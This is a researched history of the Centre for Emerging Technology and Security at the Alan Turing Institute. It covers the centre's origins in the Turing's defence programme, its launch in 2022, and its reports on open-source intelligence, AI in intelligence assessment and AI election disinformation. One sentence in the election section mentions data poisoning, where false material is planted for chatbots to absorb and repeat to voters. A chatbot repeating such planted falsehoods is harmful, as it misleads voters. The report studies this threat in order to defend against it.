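# The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS): founding and history

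## The Turing's defence and security programme before 2022

The Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) is a British policy research centre that studies what new technologies mean for national security. It opened in June 2022 inside the Alan Turing Institute (the Turing), the UK's national institute for data science and artificial intelligence (AI). Its task is to inform security policy through research across several disciplines, according to *The Alan Turing Institute launches the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2022), a notice from techUK, the technology industry's trade association. By then the Turing had been working with UK intelligence and defence agencies for almost seven years, mostly through a research programme on defence and security.

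### The institute and the agencies

The Turing dates from March 2015. According to the *Quinquennial Review of The Alan Turing Institute* (2024) by the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), the idea came from the Council for Science and Technology, an expert body that advises the government. EPSRC, which distributes public money for research in its fields, ran an open competition and then formed the institute as a joint venture with five universities: Cambridge, Edinburgh, Oxford, University College London and Warwick. The Turing originally covered only data science. It added AI in 2017 on a government recommendation, and eight more universities joined as partners in 2018.

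Most of the Turing's money was public. The government backed the institute with £42 million at the start, as ITPro's *Alan Turing Institute and GCHQ embark on Big Data research* reported. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2021-22* shows an income of £51.1 million for the year to March 2022. Research councils supplied £35 million of it, strategic and other research partners £10 million, and universities £2.3 million; the rest came from trading, investments and donations. The Turing is a charity and a company limited by guarantee. In those years each of the six founders appointed one trustee, and the founders' appointees had to hold a majority on the board. The security agencies were therefore outside partners without a founder's seat on the board.

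GCHQ, the UK's signals intelligence agency, intercepts and analyses communications and helps defend British networks through its National Cyber Security Centre. MI5, the domestic security service, works against threats such as terrorism and espionage. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the Ministry of Defence's research agency.

### From an agreement in principle to a programme

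GCHQ was the Turing's first partner in defence and security. On 4 August 2015 the two announced an agreement in principle to work together, along with the wider national security community. The next day, GCHQ (2015) said they would cooperate on training and on research into methods of data analysis "that may be applied in open access and commercial environments". That phrase suggests work that academics could publish and companies could use, rather than secret work, though GCHQ did not say so explicitly.

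Robert Hannigan, then director of GCHQ, told the press that the arrangement would let the agency's researchers work with the best people in the field and share and develop their own techniques. Howard Covington, who chaired the Turing, looked forward to joint research and to advice from CESG, GCHQ's information security arm, on the new institute's own data and information risks, ITPro reported.

This took almost two years to become a programme. On 28 June 2017 the Turing announced a collaboration with GCHQ and the Ministry of Defence. Dstl would take part, as would Joint Forces Command, the headquarters for capabilities shared by the army, navy and air force. According to Research Professional News, the partners would concentrate on data science methods, with a joint interest in intelligent data systems, the security of cyberspace, and data privacy and trust. The Turing also appointed Mark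 Briers to lead the work as strategic programme director for defence and security.

Briers was a statistician who had already worked in defence and security for more than sixteen years, according to the biography in CogX's *Mark Briers*. His 2007 Cambridge doctorate was on sequential Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a changing quantity that nobody can observe directly. A computer follows many simulated guesses and gives more weight to the ones that fit the incoming data. In 2019 Cranfield University and the Turing jointly appointed Briers professor of cyber security, based in London and at Cranfield's secure site at Shrivenham (Jacob, 2019, *Cranfield joins forces with The Alan Turing Institute*).

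Briers applied related statistical methods as lead scientist on the NHS COVID-19 app, which used Bluetooth signals between phones to work out who had been close to whom. Signal strength is a poor guide to distance. In October 2020 an update led by Briers introduced an "unscented Kalman filter", which keeps a running estimate of a quantity and corrects it with each new reading, and the app became better at identifying people who needed to isolate. The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2020-21* (2021) credits this to the defence and security programme and two other teams.

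The programme's regular research was similarly technical. Briers gave a talk in July 2019, and the examples in University of Exeter's *Defence & Security at Turing* (2019) were security in the cloud, Arabic sentiment analysis (software that judges whether a text is favourable or hostile) and a way of making a common statistical sampling method work on large datasets. The programme also funded a project on whether algorithms can help to predict and manage conflict, which the Alan Turing Institute presented in slides at Exeter. A foreign partner, Singapore's defence research agency DSO National Laboratories, signed a memorandum with the Turing and then committed £3 million over three years. Its projects included a model to detect online abuse in several languages and dialects, and software to extract locations from social media posts.

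Tim Watson became programme director in January 2022. Watson directed the Cyber Security Centre at Loughborough University and had worked with government, industry and universities for more than thirty years, according to Sims in *Government signals £100 million investment in The Alan Turing Institute*. Earlier research for the Ministry of Defence had covered automated defence, secure remote working and the insider threat (the danger from an organisation's own staff). The Turing's list of programme directors at 31 March 2022 includes both Watson and George Balston under defence and security, but no longer includes Briers. Watson later led the larger defence and national security "grand challenge" into which the Turing reorganised this work.

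### How a problem reached the researchers

Dstl's *Using the power of data science to answer world-wide challenges* (2018) describes an example of the programme's work. The Turing regularly held "data study groups", at which researchers spent a week on practical problems brought by outside organisations. Dstl asked one group whether machine learning could find flaws in software that hackers could exploit, so that defenders could repair them before an attack.

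About seventy researchers in machine learning, deep learning and computer science came to the event from universities around the country. That was the whole study group, so probably fewer worked on Dstl's problem. Dstl sent its own staff to give technical support during the week. It expected to apply the results in practice and to use them to decide where it needed more work with the Turing. The second use was perhaps more realistic, because in a week researchers can try several approaches on a dataset and see which look promising, but can hardly build a tool that a defence laboratory could rely on. Glen Hart, Dstl's technical lead, called the event "in effect, a data-centric hackathon". Dstl's account does not report how well the machine learning worked.

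The format gave the agency a range of academic opinion on a problem without first commissioning a long project, and it gave researchers a real problem from an organisation that rarely shares them. The Turing continued to run the events for all kinds of partners and made them longer. By 2021 the groups met online for three weeks, the first of which was part-time preparation, and 122 people worked on twelve challenges that year. By the time of EPSRC's review, the Turing had held twenty events with more than 1,000 participants.

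The Turing also ran longer research projects alongside these sprints. In February 2022 a team led by Vasilios Mavroudis and Chris Hicks won the first CAGE challenge, a contest in automated network defence run by The Technical Cooperation Program, an international defence science organisation. Entrants had to protect a simulated computer network against two simulated attackers of a kind that can go undetected in real networks for weeks or months. The Turing team used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise a reward, here the security of the network. It built three programs that worked together to remove attackers, shut down malicious processes and set up decoy machines. The team then published its code. Dstl took part in the challenge, and its representative saw the result as a step towards autonomous decisions in cyber defence.

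The amount the agencies paid for this work is hard to establish. The Alan Turing Institute's accounts for 2021–22 name GCHQ, Dstl and the Ministry of Defence among its strategic partners, but the table of research grants does not list them, although it gives exact sums for companies such as Accenture and Roche. According to a note in the accounts, the defence and security fund operated out of Turing Innovations Limited, the institute's trading subsidiary, which had an income of £2.7 million that year and spent £2.2 million. The accounts do not separate defence from the subsidiary's other business, so these totals give only a rough idea of the fund's scale.

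### MI5's undisclosed part

MI5 began working with the programme in 2017, according to press reports, but the public lists of partners from these years do not include it. MI5 and the Turing did not reveal the partnership until the summer of 2022, after CETaS had opened.

The year MI5 began working with the Turing is slightly less certain than the headlines suggested. ITPro's *MI5 reveals it has been working with an AI non-profit* gave 2017, which is also the year the programme began. The Stack gave the same year, but added that MI5 had worked within the programme "presumably since its establishment in 2017", which seems to be the reporter's inference from the programme's age. Two years later the Alan Turing Institute (2024) listed its government partners as GCHQ, Dstl, the Ministry of Defence "and more recently MI5". The institute may have meant that MI5 joined after the others, or only that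 MI5's name became public after theirs. The second reading is simpler and fits the press reports, but none of these accounts shows what MI5 and the Turing did together in the early years.

According to the announcement, MI5 made the partnership public because it wanted to work more closely with the institute and its academics. Open contact with university researchers is awkward for an agency that cannot admit to the relationship. MI5 also expected to contribute more openly to AI research in the UK, and expected the Turing's researchers to help it keep up with current methods and develop its own tools. It gave an example of AI it already used, software that scans images for weapons and passes likely matches to experts, who decide whether to act. ITPro did not report that the software came out of the partnership, and it may well have been MI5's own.

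Ken McCallum, MI5's director general, said the service was interested in AI because it has to work "with the clues hidden in ever-more fragmented data". Adrian Smith, the Turing's director, made much the same point in UKAuthority's report, which named the programme's other partners as Dstl, Joint Forces Command and GCHQ.

### The room for a policy centre

In October 2021, eight months before CETaS opened, the programme was advertising for a theme lead. The advertisement, in C2D3's *The Alan Turing Institute* (2021), listed the programme's current research directions, all technical, as data science fundamentals, decision support systems, cybersecurity and privacy technology. The programme's stated aims were much wider: to help the agencies keep people safe, to protect the privacy and security of citizens and institutions, and to help societies around the world benefit from new technology.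 Those aims soon raise questions that better software cannot answer, such as what an intelligence agency may properly do with material that anyone can find online.

The Turing had people working on such questions, but in a separate public policy programme that began in May 2018. By 2022 the programme had more than 45 researchers at the institute. Most of the work it highlighted that year was civilian, covering abuse on social media, AI in financial services, and a London borough's charter for the use of residents' data.

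The defence and security programme had already done some policy work of its own. In 2020–21 it produced a report on climate change and national security, for which a multidisciplinary panel examined how climate change might feed instability and conflict, and what forecasting tools could give policy makers early warning of it. The following year the programme began writing two policy papers with the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence and security think tank. The first, on the use of publicly available information for national security, came out in June 2022, the month CETaS launched. The programme's choice of a think tank as a partner suggests it had few policy staff of its own, although the Alan Turing Institute describes the collaboration simply as a new partnership.

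No document described here shows the Turing identifying a gap and proposing CETaS to fill it. The closest is a later judgement by the independent panel that reviewed the institute for EPSRC in 2023. It singled out CETaS as work that other bodies could not easily have done through ordinary research grants, because it brought policy makers together with researchers from many disciplines. The panel also remarked that advising government requires different staffing from research, because the need for a policy sets the timetable. A one-week study group is quick but addresses a technical question, and a doctoral or grant-funded project may finish long after ministers have decided.

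In 2022 Dstl and the Turing also set up a defence centre for AI research, with a different role from CETaS and money from the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser. Dstl's *Launching the AI Research Centre for Defence* describes its purpose as working on the problems that hold back AI capability. ITPro's *Government launches Defence Centre for AI Research* lists war gaming, managing many sensors at once, learning from small amounts of data, and AI ethics, the one topic closer to policy. Officials wanted CETaS to provide expertise from outside government, including in publicly available information, according to SLPI's *New UK center will help fight information war*. Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made such information newly valuable, and some had already complained that the government's use of it was "fragmented".

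## The launch in June 2022 and the founding leadership

The Alan Turing Institute launched CETaS in early June 2022, a little over three months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The announcement, which techUK carried on 8 June, said the centre's mission was to "inform UK security policy through evidence-based, interdisciplinary research on emerging technology issues". By August 2026, when the institute was advertising for staff, the aim had become to "strengthen UK security". *The Future of Open Source Intelligence for UK National Security* (Janjeva, Harris and Byrne, 2022), one of two papers CETaS released at the launch, lists the centre's subjects as data science, AI, cyber security and privacy technology. CETaS was to write for policymakers about almost the same subjects that the defence and security programme had listed in its job advertisement the previous October.

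Paul Killworth, the government's deputy chief scientific adviser for national security, called the centre an innovative approach that would help to "maintain the UK as a leading voice in international security". Adrian Smith, the Turing's director, put more weight on advising policymakers. In a statement that Tech Monitor printed on launch day, he said the centre would bring together expertise from around the world to give them the best analysis available. Neither techUK nor Tech Monitor reported who was paying for the centre.

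The Alan Turing Institute's *Annual Report 2022-23* places CETaS within the defence and security programme and describes its research as independent. That independence is in some tension with the programme's partnerships, which included the agencies whose policies CETaS would study. After the first year Killworth said that the centre's research "speaks directly to the needs of national security leaders" and called it "an invaluable partner". This praise, from a user of the research and printed in the Institute's own annual report, is decent evidence that officials found the work useful, but it doesn't show how freely the centre could criticise them. The launch papers are better evidence of that, and one of them was fairly blunt.

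### Two papers about public information

The shorter paper, *The Information Battlefield*, was about disinformation in the Ukraine war. Tech Monitor did not name its authors but summarised their argument. Russia was using well-established methods, mainly misleading posts and videos on social media, to influence both Russians and Ukrainians. What had changed was how much outsiders could check for themselves. Commercial satellites had photographed the Russian build-up near the border in the weeks before the invasion. NASA, the American space agency, runs a public system that finds active fires in satellite images, and it was showing hot spots that pointed to Russian attacks almost as they happened. Meanwhile the Russian government was denying that there was a war and blaming Ukrainian terrorists. (A satellite can detect a fire but not who started it, so the fire map needed other evidence beside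 it.)

Western intelligence agencies were also releasing secret material on Russia's invasion plans and its attempts to fake a pretext. According to the paper, this had helped to counter Russian disinformation "among Western audiences". That claim does not cover the Russians and Ukrainians Russia was targeting. Alexi Drew, an analyst at the research organisation RAND Europe who commented on the paper for Tech Monitor, was enthusiastic about open-source work but warned that well-meaning people may spread new errors if they analyse data without the expertise to be sure of their findings.

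The paper with RUSI was much longer and dealt with the British government's own practices. It distinguishes publicly available information from open-source intelligence, which analysts produce from that information. In an early example, from 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies were following traffic-jam alerts on Google Maps, which stretched over 40 kilometres from the Russian city of Belgorod towards the Ukrainian border. A satellite company had told them that no tents were visible, a sign that troops were on the move. The researchers correctly identified the Russian advance before most of the public knew of it.

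Janjeva and colleagues argued that if ordinary people can see an invasion coming at about the same time as officials with privileged sources, governments need a stronger reason to keep a given piece of intelligence secret. Public information can also protect covert sources, because an official who learned something from one can point to a public satellite image that shows the same thing. And it can make secret collection more efficient, since agencies don't need to use covert methods to find what anyone can look up.

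The study draws on the literature and on online interviews and focus groups, held between January and March 2022, with 34 people from government, law enforcement, companies, universities and civil society. The researchers found most of their interviewees through their institutions' existing contacts. Because the study was unclassified, they could not examine the agencies' capabilities in depth. The study is a good record of practitioners' complaints, but a weaker guide to how widespread or serious each problem was.

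One complaint was that open-source work was fragmented, with different parts of government working separately under different definitions and permissions. Interviewees broadly agreed that freely available ship-tracking data was public information, but disagreed about whether the most advanced and expensive commercial products were. Even departments that wanted to cooperate could find it hard. Two might each collect satellite images, try to pool them, and discover that they had collected quite different kinds. Some foreign commentators had proposed a single open-source agency as the solution. The paper rejected this for Britain, at least for the time being, because of the risk that it would cut open-source work off from the rest of intelligence.

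The other main complaint was about a culture in which analysts and officials tended to trust secret material more, even though a "secret" stamp often reflects the sensitivity of the source rather than the value of the information. One government interviewee described an emergency meeting at which everybody arrives with a basic picture from the news, then someone presents the secret intelligence and the discussion shifts towards it. Working conditions at the agencies reinforce the bias, because regulations and technical restrictions can make it harder for a security-cleared analyst to search the internet than for a private citizen. An academic compared such analysts to a weather forecaster who has the latest models but cannot see the rain outside the window.

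Some distrust of open-source material was reasonable, and the paper partly accepted the case for it. The agencies had spent decades developing ways to test what human sources told them, whereas an analyst working from the internet often had to judge reliability alone. Footage of a riot, for example, can reappear online as supposed proof of a war crime somewhere else. The paper recommended developing the same kind of checking for open-source material.

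The paper's most striking figures come from a single official, the same one who described the emergency meeting. The official suggested that funding for open-source investigation might be as little as 1% relative to classified sources, while open sources supplied between 35% and 90% of intelligence. That range is so wide that it is hardly an estimate, and Janjeva and colleagues do not explain what the official was counting. Some funding gap is to be expected, because public information is often cheaper to collect and an efficient government would probably spend less on it for the same return, though perhaps not a hundred times less. The chief of Defence Intelligence had similarly said in public that highly classified information was "perhaps about a fifth" of what the post required, but the other four-fifths need not all be open-source. Janjeva and colleagues acknowledged that such values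 are difficult to assign and asked departments to find out.

The paper's recommendations were mostly administrative. It recommended that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates government business, promote open-source intelligence as a core discipline, and it proposed a common training course. New money should go mainly to departments that do not already bear the costs of secrecy. The paper also recommended that the Home Office and the National Police Chiefs' Council explain when collecting public information requires legal authorisation, because staff were avoiding some sources for fear of breaking the rules. It said this caution could be counterproductive, and noted that human rights law requires an agency to use a search engine rather than a more intrusive covert method if the search engine will provide the information.

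None of this required secret knowledge or new software, and an agency might have found it awkward to publish such criticism of itself. This makes it a fair early example of what CETaS could add to the programme's technical work. However, RUSI did much of the work. Ardi Janjeva and Joe Byrne were research fellows at RUSI, and only Alexander Harris, a research associate in the defence and security programme, worked at the Turing.

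### Alexander Babuta and the first staff

Alexander Babuta, who became the centre's director, also came from RUSI. He had a first degree in linguistics and a master's in crime science from University College London, with a dissertation on how police might use data science to assess the risk to missing children. He also studied for a doctorate in criminology, critically assessing data-driven ways of judging the risk of violence. According to RUSI's *Alexander Babuta*, he was a research fellow at the think tank and, in 2019–20, lead researcher on its GCHQ-sponsored project on AI and national security.

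The project produced *Artificial Intelligence and UK National Security* (2020) by Babuta, Oswald and Janjeva, a paper on policy considerations for the government. Babuta told the Financial Times that it was "safe to assume" that hostile actors would use AI against Britain in several ways, and that the spread of connected devices and smart cities would multiply the risks. The security agencies therefore needed arrangements that let them "innovate and adapt in a controlled way", or they might fall behind, according to RUSI's *UK intelligence urged to step up AI use to counter cyber threats* (2020).

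Both halves reappeared in CETaS's first year, when it published an analysis of the security risks from AI voice cloning, which hostile actors could use, and a report on machine learning in intelligence analysis, which the agencies might adopt themselves. The Alan Turing Institute lists both among the centre's early publications. The RUSI project had also tried a similar way of working, in which researchers outside government examined a question that mattered to an intelligence agency and published their answer. Janjeva worked on the 2020 and 2022 papers and later joined CETaS as a senior research associate, according to *Ardi Janjeva*, a profile by CREST, which publishes research on security threats. At the start, a small group of people carried this line of research from RUSI to CETaS.

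Babuta left RUSI in February 2021 to become AI futures lead at the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a body within the UK government. Babuta then joined the Turing as theme lead for national security and technology policy within the defence and security programme. *Alexander Babuta*, a conference biography from DGI, lists that title and a role as vice-chair of a data ethics committee in Essex. The biography does not give a start date for the Turing post, but the programme was advertising for a theme lead in October 2021.

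The date of Babuta's promotion to director is also uncertain. He held the title by 24 April 2024, when Carter (2024) quoted him as director of CETaS in *AI Key for National Security, Says New Turing Institute Report*. An undated author page, Internet Policy Review's *Alexander Babuta*, lists him as "Director of National Security and Policy" at the Turing, which may be a wider job that included CETaS or an earlier name for the same one. He may well have led the centre from its first day, since a theme lead for technology policy was the obvious choice, but these sources do not confirm it.

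George Balston, deputy director of the defence and security programme, also contributed to the early policy work. He had been a researcher, data scientist and technical lead in government, and had a first-class degree in music. RUSI's *George Balston* describes him as leading a joint project between the Turing and RUSI on what privacy-enhancing technologies, which let organisations analyse or share data without exposing all of it, mean for national security. In its first year, CETaS published a report on the use of these technologies in intelligence and surveillance, probably the outcome of that project. Balston's title was with the programme, though, not the centre, and techUK's launch notice did not name any CETaS staff or an advisory board.

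### The technical centre launched the same summer

On 14 July 2022, about five weeks after techUK's notice, Dstl announced that it and the Turing had set up the defence centre for AI research. The centre is easy to confuse with other bodies because its name varies between sources. Dstl called it the AI Research Centre for Defence (ARC-D) and said it had first been named the Defence Centre for AI Research (DARC). ITPro used the earlier name but abbreviated it to DCAR, and placed the centre within the Ministry of Defence's Defence Artificial Intelligence Centre. Later, National Technology News' *Alan Turing Institute announces new programme to defend UK against cyber-attacks* listed a "Defence Artificial Intelligence Research Centre" at the Turing, apparently the same body. The Turing also had a separate Applied Research Centre for Defence and Security (ARC), which built software and demonstrators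 for partners who needed an answer quickly.

The Ministry of Defence funded ARC-D, which was part of the government's Defence AI Strategy, published that June. Dstl expected ARC-D to create at least five to eight academic posts from September 2022 and to draw in researchers from universities around the country. They would work on technical questions such as the limits of AI models. Dstl thought many of the results would be relevant to the wider economy as well as the armed forces. CETaS researchers interviewed practitioners, held workshops with officials and wrote reports with recommendations.

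The two centres' work overlapped in places. Glen Hart of Dstl said that ARC-D would focus on "developing and applying AI ethically in defence contexts", and its programme included "human-centric AI", meaning systems designed around the people who use them. CETaS covered a related subject in its first year, in its report on how intelligence analysts and machine learning systems might work as a team.

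## How CETaS works and how it grew

Government bodies commission some of CETaS's research. GCHQ and the Joint Intelligence Organisation (JIO), for example, commissioned a project on how analysts should tell ministers and senior officials that AI had contributed to an intelligence assessment, and what those readers would need to know before relying on it. The JIO, which is part of the Cabinet Office, does not collect intelligence itself. Its analysts write these assessments by combining the intelligence agencies' reports with other information. *AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024) reports the findings of the research, which ran from June 2023 to January 2024.

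### A commission from GCHQ and the JIO

The problem is older than AI. In 2004 Lord Butler's review of the intelligence on Iraq's weapons found that several key judgements by the Joint Intelligence Committee did not properly reflect the limits of the underlying intelligence. The government then created a Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets common standards for analysts. Under these standards, analysts describe likelihood in fixed terms from a scale called the Probability Yardstick and add a statement of confidence. AI brings new kinds of uncertainty, which analysts may find hard to express in the same terms.

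The researchers reviewed the literature and held interviews and focus groups with 30 people, including intelligence analysts, assessment staff and other officials. In January 2024 they ran a tabletop exercise in which 16 senior officials from several departments and agencies worked through a fictional election security crisis. The officials received assessments supposedly based on a machine learning classifier, software that sorts items into categories. The classifier was technically plausible but fictional, and the researchers made up its results.

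The officials questioned this material much harder than they would usually question other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect an event than to work out its cause. They would use its findings to start an investigation, but not as the only ground for drastic action. They were all uncomfortable with models that nobody could interpret. Technical knowledge varied so much that the experts led the conversation and left others out of parts of it. One official, who said they knew very little about AI, "just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision".

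The test was small, with sixteen people and one scenario. Hughes and colleagues also acknowledged that people may behave differently when they know researchers are watching. An official might ask for more reassurance in front of colleagues than in a real emergency, when there may be no time to ask.

Hughes and colleagues nonetheless supported using AI. The common standards require an assessment to be comprehensive, and human analysts cannot read all the data that might be relevant. If AI would find patterns that they miss, refusing to use it could breach the standards. But the researchers also warned that AI could make familiar errors worse. A model that learned from past military assessments might repeat them instead of judging present circumstances. An early AI warning of an attack might keep influencing a minister even after human analysts had judged the risk to be lower. The researchers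 also cited a 2022 study that found model performance declined over time in 91% of cases, as new data diverged from the data the models had learned from. Analysts can check the results by hand, but that may use up the time that AI saved.

The researchers' solution was to simplify the technical information in stages. An analyst would start with several measures, such as the model's error rates and the origin of its training data, and reduce them to two, its accuracy and its past consistency. The analyst would then combine these into one rating of statistical confidence, which would help determine the wording of the final assessment. This suits a minister with little time, but a very accurate model with a short record and a mediocre one with a long record could end up with similar ratings. The researchers partly dealt with this by recommending a layered approach, with a plain assessment for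 everyone and technical details on request.

The report made five other recommendations. The Professional Head should write guidance on how to describe AI's limitations and when to mention its use at all, since a minor use may not be worth a reader's attention. The government's academy for intelligence assessment should find out what training analysts need. Decision-makers and their staff should receive basic briefings on AI, with short expert briefings available just before high-stakes meetings. The most demanding proposal was a formal accreditation programme for AI systems used in intelligence analysis. The intelligence agencies already had detailed AI policies, but the government had no formally agreed minimum technical standards for such systems.

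The government responded on 23 April 2024, the day the report came out, in a news story titled *AI will be key to future national security decision making*. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promised to "carefully consider the findings". The announcement mentioned existing work, such as a framework for the use of generative AI in government, but did not commit ministers to any of the six recommendations. A general election in July brought in a different government. Public sources on the project do not make clear whether the accreditation programme or the new guidance was ever introduced.

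### Elections, from warning to evidence

The centre published its work on elections in several parts, so later findings could correct the first impression. The first report came out in late May 2024, a few weeks before the general election. Its researchers counted 112 national elections held since January 2023 or due in 2024, and found examples of AI-enabled interference in 19, according to UKAuthority's *Alan Turing Institute warns of AI threats to general election*. That is 17%, but the total includes elections that had not yet happened, so the share among those already held must have been higher. The count also doesn't measure how much interference there was in each election.

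The researchers found little evidence that AI had changed any result. Think Digital Partners' *Time running out to counter AI threats before election* (2024) reported that they were more worried about indirect damage, such as voters no longer knowing which material was real. Deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio, could also stir up hatred against politicians and put them in danger. The researchers' report said that smears and false claims that a candidate had withdrawn were likely to appear before the vote, misleading information about where and how to vote during it, and invented claims of fraud afterwards. It urged the Electoral Commission and the communications regulator, Ofcom, to seek voluntary agreements with the parties on their use of AI. It also proposed that officials rehearse their response to a deepfake of a candidate.

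In September CETaS published an analysis of the British and European elections. The researchers confirmed only 16 viral cases of AI disinformation or deepfakes in the British campaign and found no evidence of a meaningful effect on the result, according to Thom Carter's *No Evidence That AI Misinformation Impacted UK Election Results*. A third report, published in November, included the US presidential election. The researchers found "far higher – albeit still relatively moderate – volumes" of viral AI disinformation than in earlier elections, as quoted in Gilbert + Tobin's *How much did AI disrupt the year of elections*. DIGIT reported that they also wanted compulsory lessons on deepfakes and fact-checking in primary and secondary schools.

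In January 2025 Sam Stockwell, the lead author, submitted the findings to the Commons committee on public administration and constitutional affairs, which was reviewing the general election. *Written evidence from The Alan Turing Institute* reported that CETaS had found "no conclusive evidence" that AI-generated falsehoods meaningfully affected election results across 2024. There was little such content compared with ordinary false statements by politicians and influencers, and people who consumed deepfakes often already agreed with them. AI material therefore tended to harden existing divisions and did little to move undecided voters.

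This is a reasonable reading of the cases, but it does not prove that AI had no effect. For the British campaign, CETaS monitored published accounts of how people were using AI, and these probably missed much of what circulated in private messages. To measure influence, researchers would also need to know who saw a deepfake and how they voted. Some of the missing evidence could come from social media platforms. According to Intersec (2025), CETaS had recommended in the November report that platforms be required to give access to data on harmful disinformation campaigns.

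The evidence to Parliament described some harms that election results would not reveal. Fake pornographic images had targeted female politicians, many of whom said they were distressed, and Stockwell warned that more such cases might discourage women from standing. Fear of AI had also caused harm. When one candidate's profile picture looked as if it had been edited with AI, people wrongly claimed that the candidate did not exist, and the candidate received online abuse. But AI had helped fact-checkers decide which political claims to examine first.

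Stockwell asked the Ministry of Justice to review whether electoral law, much of which predates AI, could deal with these threats. Online campaign material already had to carry a label identifying who was behind it, but parties did not have to disclose that they had edited an image. Stockwell therefore also recommended amending the Elections Act 2022 so that edited adverts would carry a record of what had changed and who had changed it.

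The series continued with *From Deepfake Scams to Poisoned Chatbots* (Stockwell, 2025), which used data from the three earlier reports to identify new threats in that year's elections. These included attempts to lower turnout, financial scams that exploited campaigns, and data poisoning, in which someone plants false material for chatbots to absorb and repeat to voters. A reassuring finding about 2024 could therefore go out of date fairly quickly, and Stockwell proposed further protections for the 2026 elections.

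### People and partners

The centre's publications and job advertisements show more about how its subjects and partnerships grew than about its size. In December 2022 Anna Knack, Richard Carter and Babuta published the report on how analysts and machine learning systems could work together. The following July, Carter wrote an article on language models with GCHQ's chief data scientist, whose byline was "Adam C". A December 2023 study of generative AI drew on interviews with more than 50 experts, and one of its authors, Anna Gausen, was a student on placement at the Turing. Bylines are a poor guide to the number of employees because they mix staff with students, visiting fellows and academics from elsewhere.

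In April 2025 CETaS led a report with academics from Cardiff University on the security of British AI research. Foreign states may want that research for its commercial or military value. *Alan Turing Institute warns of security risk to AI research*, by Say, lists espionage, theft and "duplicitous collaboration" among the dangers. According to Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025), the report found that awareness of the risks varied across universities and that researchers had little incentive to follow existing government guidance.

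In January 2026, a partnership with Imperial College London produced *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026). AI assurance is the work of checking that a system does what its makers promise, lawfully and without unwanted effects. The paper drew on interviews with 15 people from government and industry, held between August and October 2025, and found large differences between organisations. Security agencies had adopted AI early, when few companies offered to test it, and so had built up their own staff and methods. The armed forces had "pockets of excellence" but too few experts, and relied more on contractors. Police forces varied, and many were only beginning. Imperial's Centre for Sectoral Economic Performance supported the research. Karner, Knack and colleagues hoped that better assurance would help a British industry to grow,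 an economic purpose that the early CETaS reports lacked.

According to the paper's biographies, Natasha Karner, a research associate, worked both in the centre and in AI for Data-Driven Advantage, a defence policy team at the Turing. Knack, by then a senior research associate and lead researcher at CETaS, ran that team. Carolyn Ashurst led the centre's work on trust in AI for national security. Other researchers had stayed for several years, including Janjeva, who had come from RUSI and was an author of the centre's forecast for 2026. According to *CETaS Outlook* (Stockwell, Lloyd and Janjeva, 2026), the team met government and industry partners every quarter to discuss technological trends.

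Outsiders could follow the centre's work by joining the CETaS Network. The University of Aberdeen's *Join the CETaS network* described it as free and open to students, researchers, practitioners and other experts. Members received research news and invitations to workshops and events. The notice is undated and gives no membership figure, so it is weak evidence of the centre's reach.

CETaS was still recruiting in 2026. In April it advertised for a research associate on a fixed-term contract, at £45,000 to £50,000 a year. In the summer it advertised a post with the same title and salary, for one year with a possible extension. This may have been a second post, or the first one readvertised because the centre had not filled it. Both advertisements required eligibility for security clearance, and the duties in the second included helping to find new research partners and funding.

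The April 2024 report describes Babuta as both director of CETaS and the Turing's director of national security and policy, so he held the two jobs at the same time. UKAuthority still quoted him as director of CETaS in late May 2024. No source on the centre's later work reports that he left or names a successor, and the 2026 advertisements do not mention a director, so it is uncertain who was running CETaS by then.

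### A new mission

The April 2024 report and the Imperial paper of January 2026 both still gave the launch mission of informing security policy. Alan Turing Institute's *Research Associate, Centre for Emerging Technology and Security* (2026), an advertisement of 13 April, gives a different mission, to "strengthen UK security through pioneering research and insights on emerging technologies". The mission probably changed between January and April 2026, but it could have changed earlier, since authors often copy a standard description from one report to the next.

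The new wording gives the centre a more direct part in security. Showing that an agency's plan is bad can inform policy and may also strengthen security, but "strengthening security" more naturally suggests helping the plan succeed. The advertisement put "enabling innovation" first among the centre's tasks, meaning advising the national security community on using AI effectively and responsibly. Assessing global threats came second and shaping policy third. The centre's emphasis changed more than its work did. CETaS had advised the agencies on using AI since its first year, and the summer advertisement still described a team with expertise in criminology, law and ethics as well as computing.

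### How independent is it?

The government described both CETaS and its 2024 report as independent when it published the report. But the bodies that commissioned the report had chosen its question, and their leaders wrote the foreword. In it, Anne Keast-Butler, the director of GCHQ, and Madeleine Alessandri, who chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, called the report "welcome" and "groundbreaking". Amy Harland, who co-wrote the report with three others, was both a visiting fellow at CETaS and a senior diplomat working on digital transformation at the Foreign Office. The defence and security programme, GCHQ's long-standing partner, supported the research.

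Officials could also influence other projects. A steering committee of policymakers and practitioners guided the focus of the centre's papers, according to Safe and Trusted AI's *Anna Gausen co-authors research paper* (2024). This probably made the papers more useful to government, but it also let some of their likely readers help decide what CETaS studied.

The agencies that CETaS studies may also help decide who joins it. In its summer 2026 advertisement, the Alan Turing Institute warned that the government's defence and security partners might check a candidate before it made an offer. Applicants agreed that the Turing could pass on their name, date of birth and home address. For many posts in the wider defence programme, nationality, place of birth or foreign connections could also limit eligibility. Such checks are normal for people who will work with intelligence staff.

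The main stated safeguard is a disclaimer by Hughes and colleagues that all views were their own and not necessarily those of the Turing or any other organisation. They also published their methods, research questions and the limits of the study, so readers can judge how far the evidence supports the conclusions, but readers cannot check the interviews because the officials are anonymous. They did not explain whether GCHQ or the JIO could ask for changes before publication. They thanked several people for comments on a draft, including David Omand, a former director of GCHQ, and four people identified only by their first names.

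The findings are better evidence than the disclaimer that CETaS researchers can publicly criticise the way government manages AI. CETaS told its commissioners that they lacked agreed technical standards for AI and that some senior officials did not understand AI well enough. It told regulators that they had left parties without clear guidance before an election. Karner and colleagues quoted interviewees who called AI assurance in defence "nascent" and "not mature", although the Ministry of Defence was a partner of the Turing.

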